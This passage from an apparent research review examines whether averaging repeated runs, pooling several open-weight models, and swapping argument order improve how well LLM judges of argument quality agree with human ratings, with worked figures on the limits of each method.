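Both models became much more consistent, but their agreement with people hardly changed. Gemma was also more consistent than Llama but no closer to the human labels. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from something the runs have in common, which more runs would not remove. Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh do not report accuracy for single runs, so the effect of averaging itself is unknown. Their percentages are also not corrected for chance agreement.

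Averaging runs does not remove a bias that has the same effect in every run. A second experiment in the same study gives a possible example. When the prompt named the speaker as a man or a woman and added a prejudiced statement, the open-weight models' ratings moved by 0.03 to 0.19 points on average, on scales of one or two points. Some of the movement may have another cause, since the researchers changed the model's general instructions at the same time.

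### Combining different models

Pooling different models helps more than pooling repeated runs of one model, provided that the models make different mistakes. If every judge correlates with people at *r* and with every other judge at ρ, the average of a very large panel correlates with people at *r*/√ρ. In the twelve-model study, Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had correlations of about 0.47 with the crowdworkers and 0.83 with each other. A very large panel of such judges would therefore reach only about 0.52. If equally accurate judges correlated with each other at only 0.45, the limit would be 0.70, but models that differ this much from Llama-70B have tended to be weaker judges.

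Sternlicht and colleagues combined 15 judges into a panel to evaluate debate speeches. The panel beat its best open-weight member but did no better than GPT-4.1 alone. Because the panel included closed models, the result doesn't show what a purely open-weight panel could do.

### Showing each pair in both orders

Order swapping targets one error that judges share, which is favoring an argument because of its position. The judge compares the same two arguments twice, with their order reversed the second time. The verdict stands if the same argument wins both times, and otherwise the researcher usually records a tie.

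Suppose a judge rates argument X one point higher than argument Y but adds three points to whichever comes first. X wins by four points when it is first and loses by two when it is second. Averaging the two margins gives the correct answer, X by one point. But if the judge reports only a winner, the two verdicts conflict and the pair becomes a tie, which avoids a possible false winner but doesn't identify the true one. Swapping the order therefore works best when the model also gives a margin or a probability.

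Agreement after swapping can also be misleadingly high when it leaves out the hard pairs, where the judge's choice changed with the order. The smaller Gemma 4 model agreed with the crowd on 78.5% of the pairs where it chose the same winner in both orders, but it changed its choice on about 30% of human-written pairs. If both figures describe the same set of pairs and the changed choices count as 50% agreement, its agreement over all pairs is about 70%.

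Swapping the positions of the two arguments also doesn't remove biases that depend on content. A judge that prefers long arguments will choose the longer one in either position. The closest evidence that changing the order improves agreement with people comes from GPT-3.5, a closed model. It agreed better with experts when Dhole and colleagues averaged its ratings over three orders of the quality dimensions.

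### Measured and expected gains

Training on similar ratings, adding personas to a trained model and averaging repeated answers have all improved open-weight judges' agreement with human ratings of arguments, though averaging helped very little. Voting among open-weight models and swapping the order of the arguments should also help in theory, but their effect on agreement with people has not been measured. Voting could be tested without running a model, by combining the labels that Ocampo and colleagues have released from all twelve models, rebuilding the ranking and comparing it with the crowdworkers'. Testing order swapping would require new judgments with every pair reversed.
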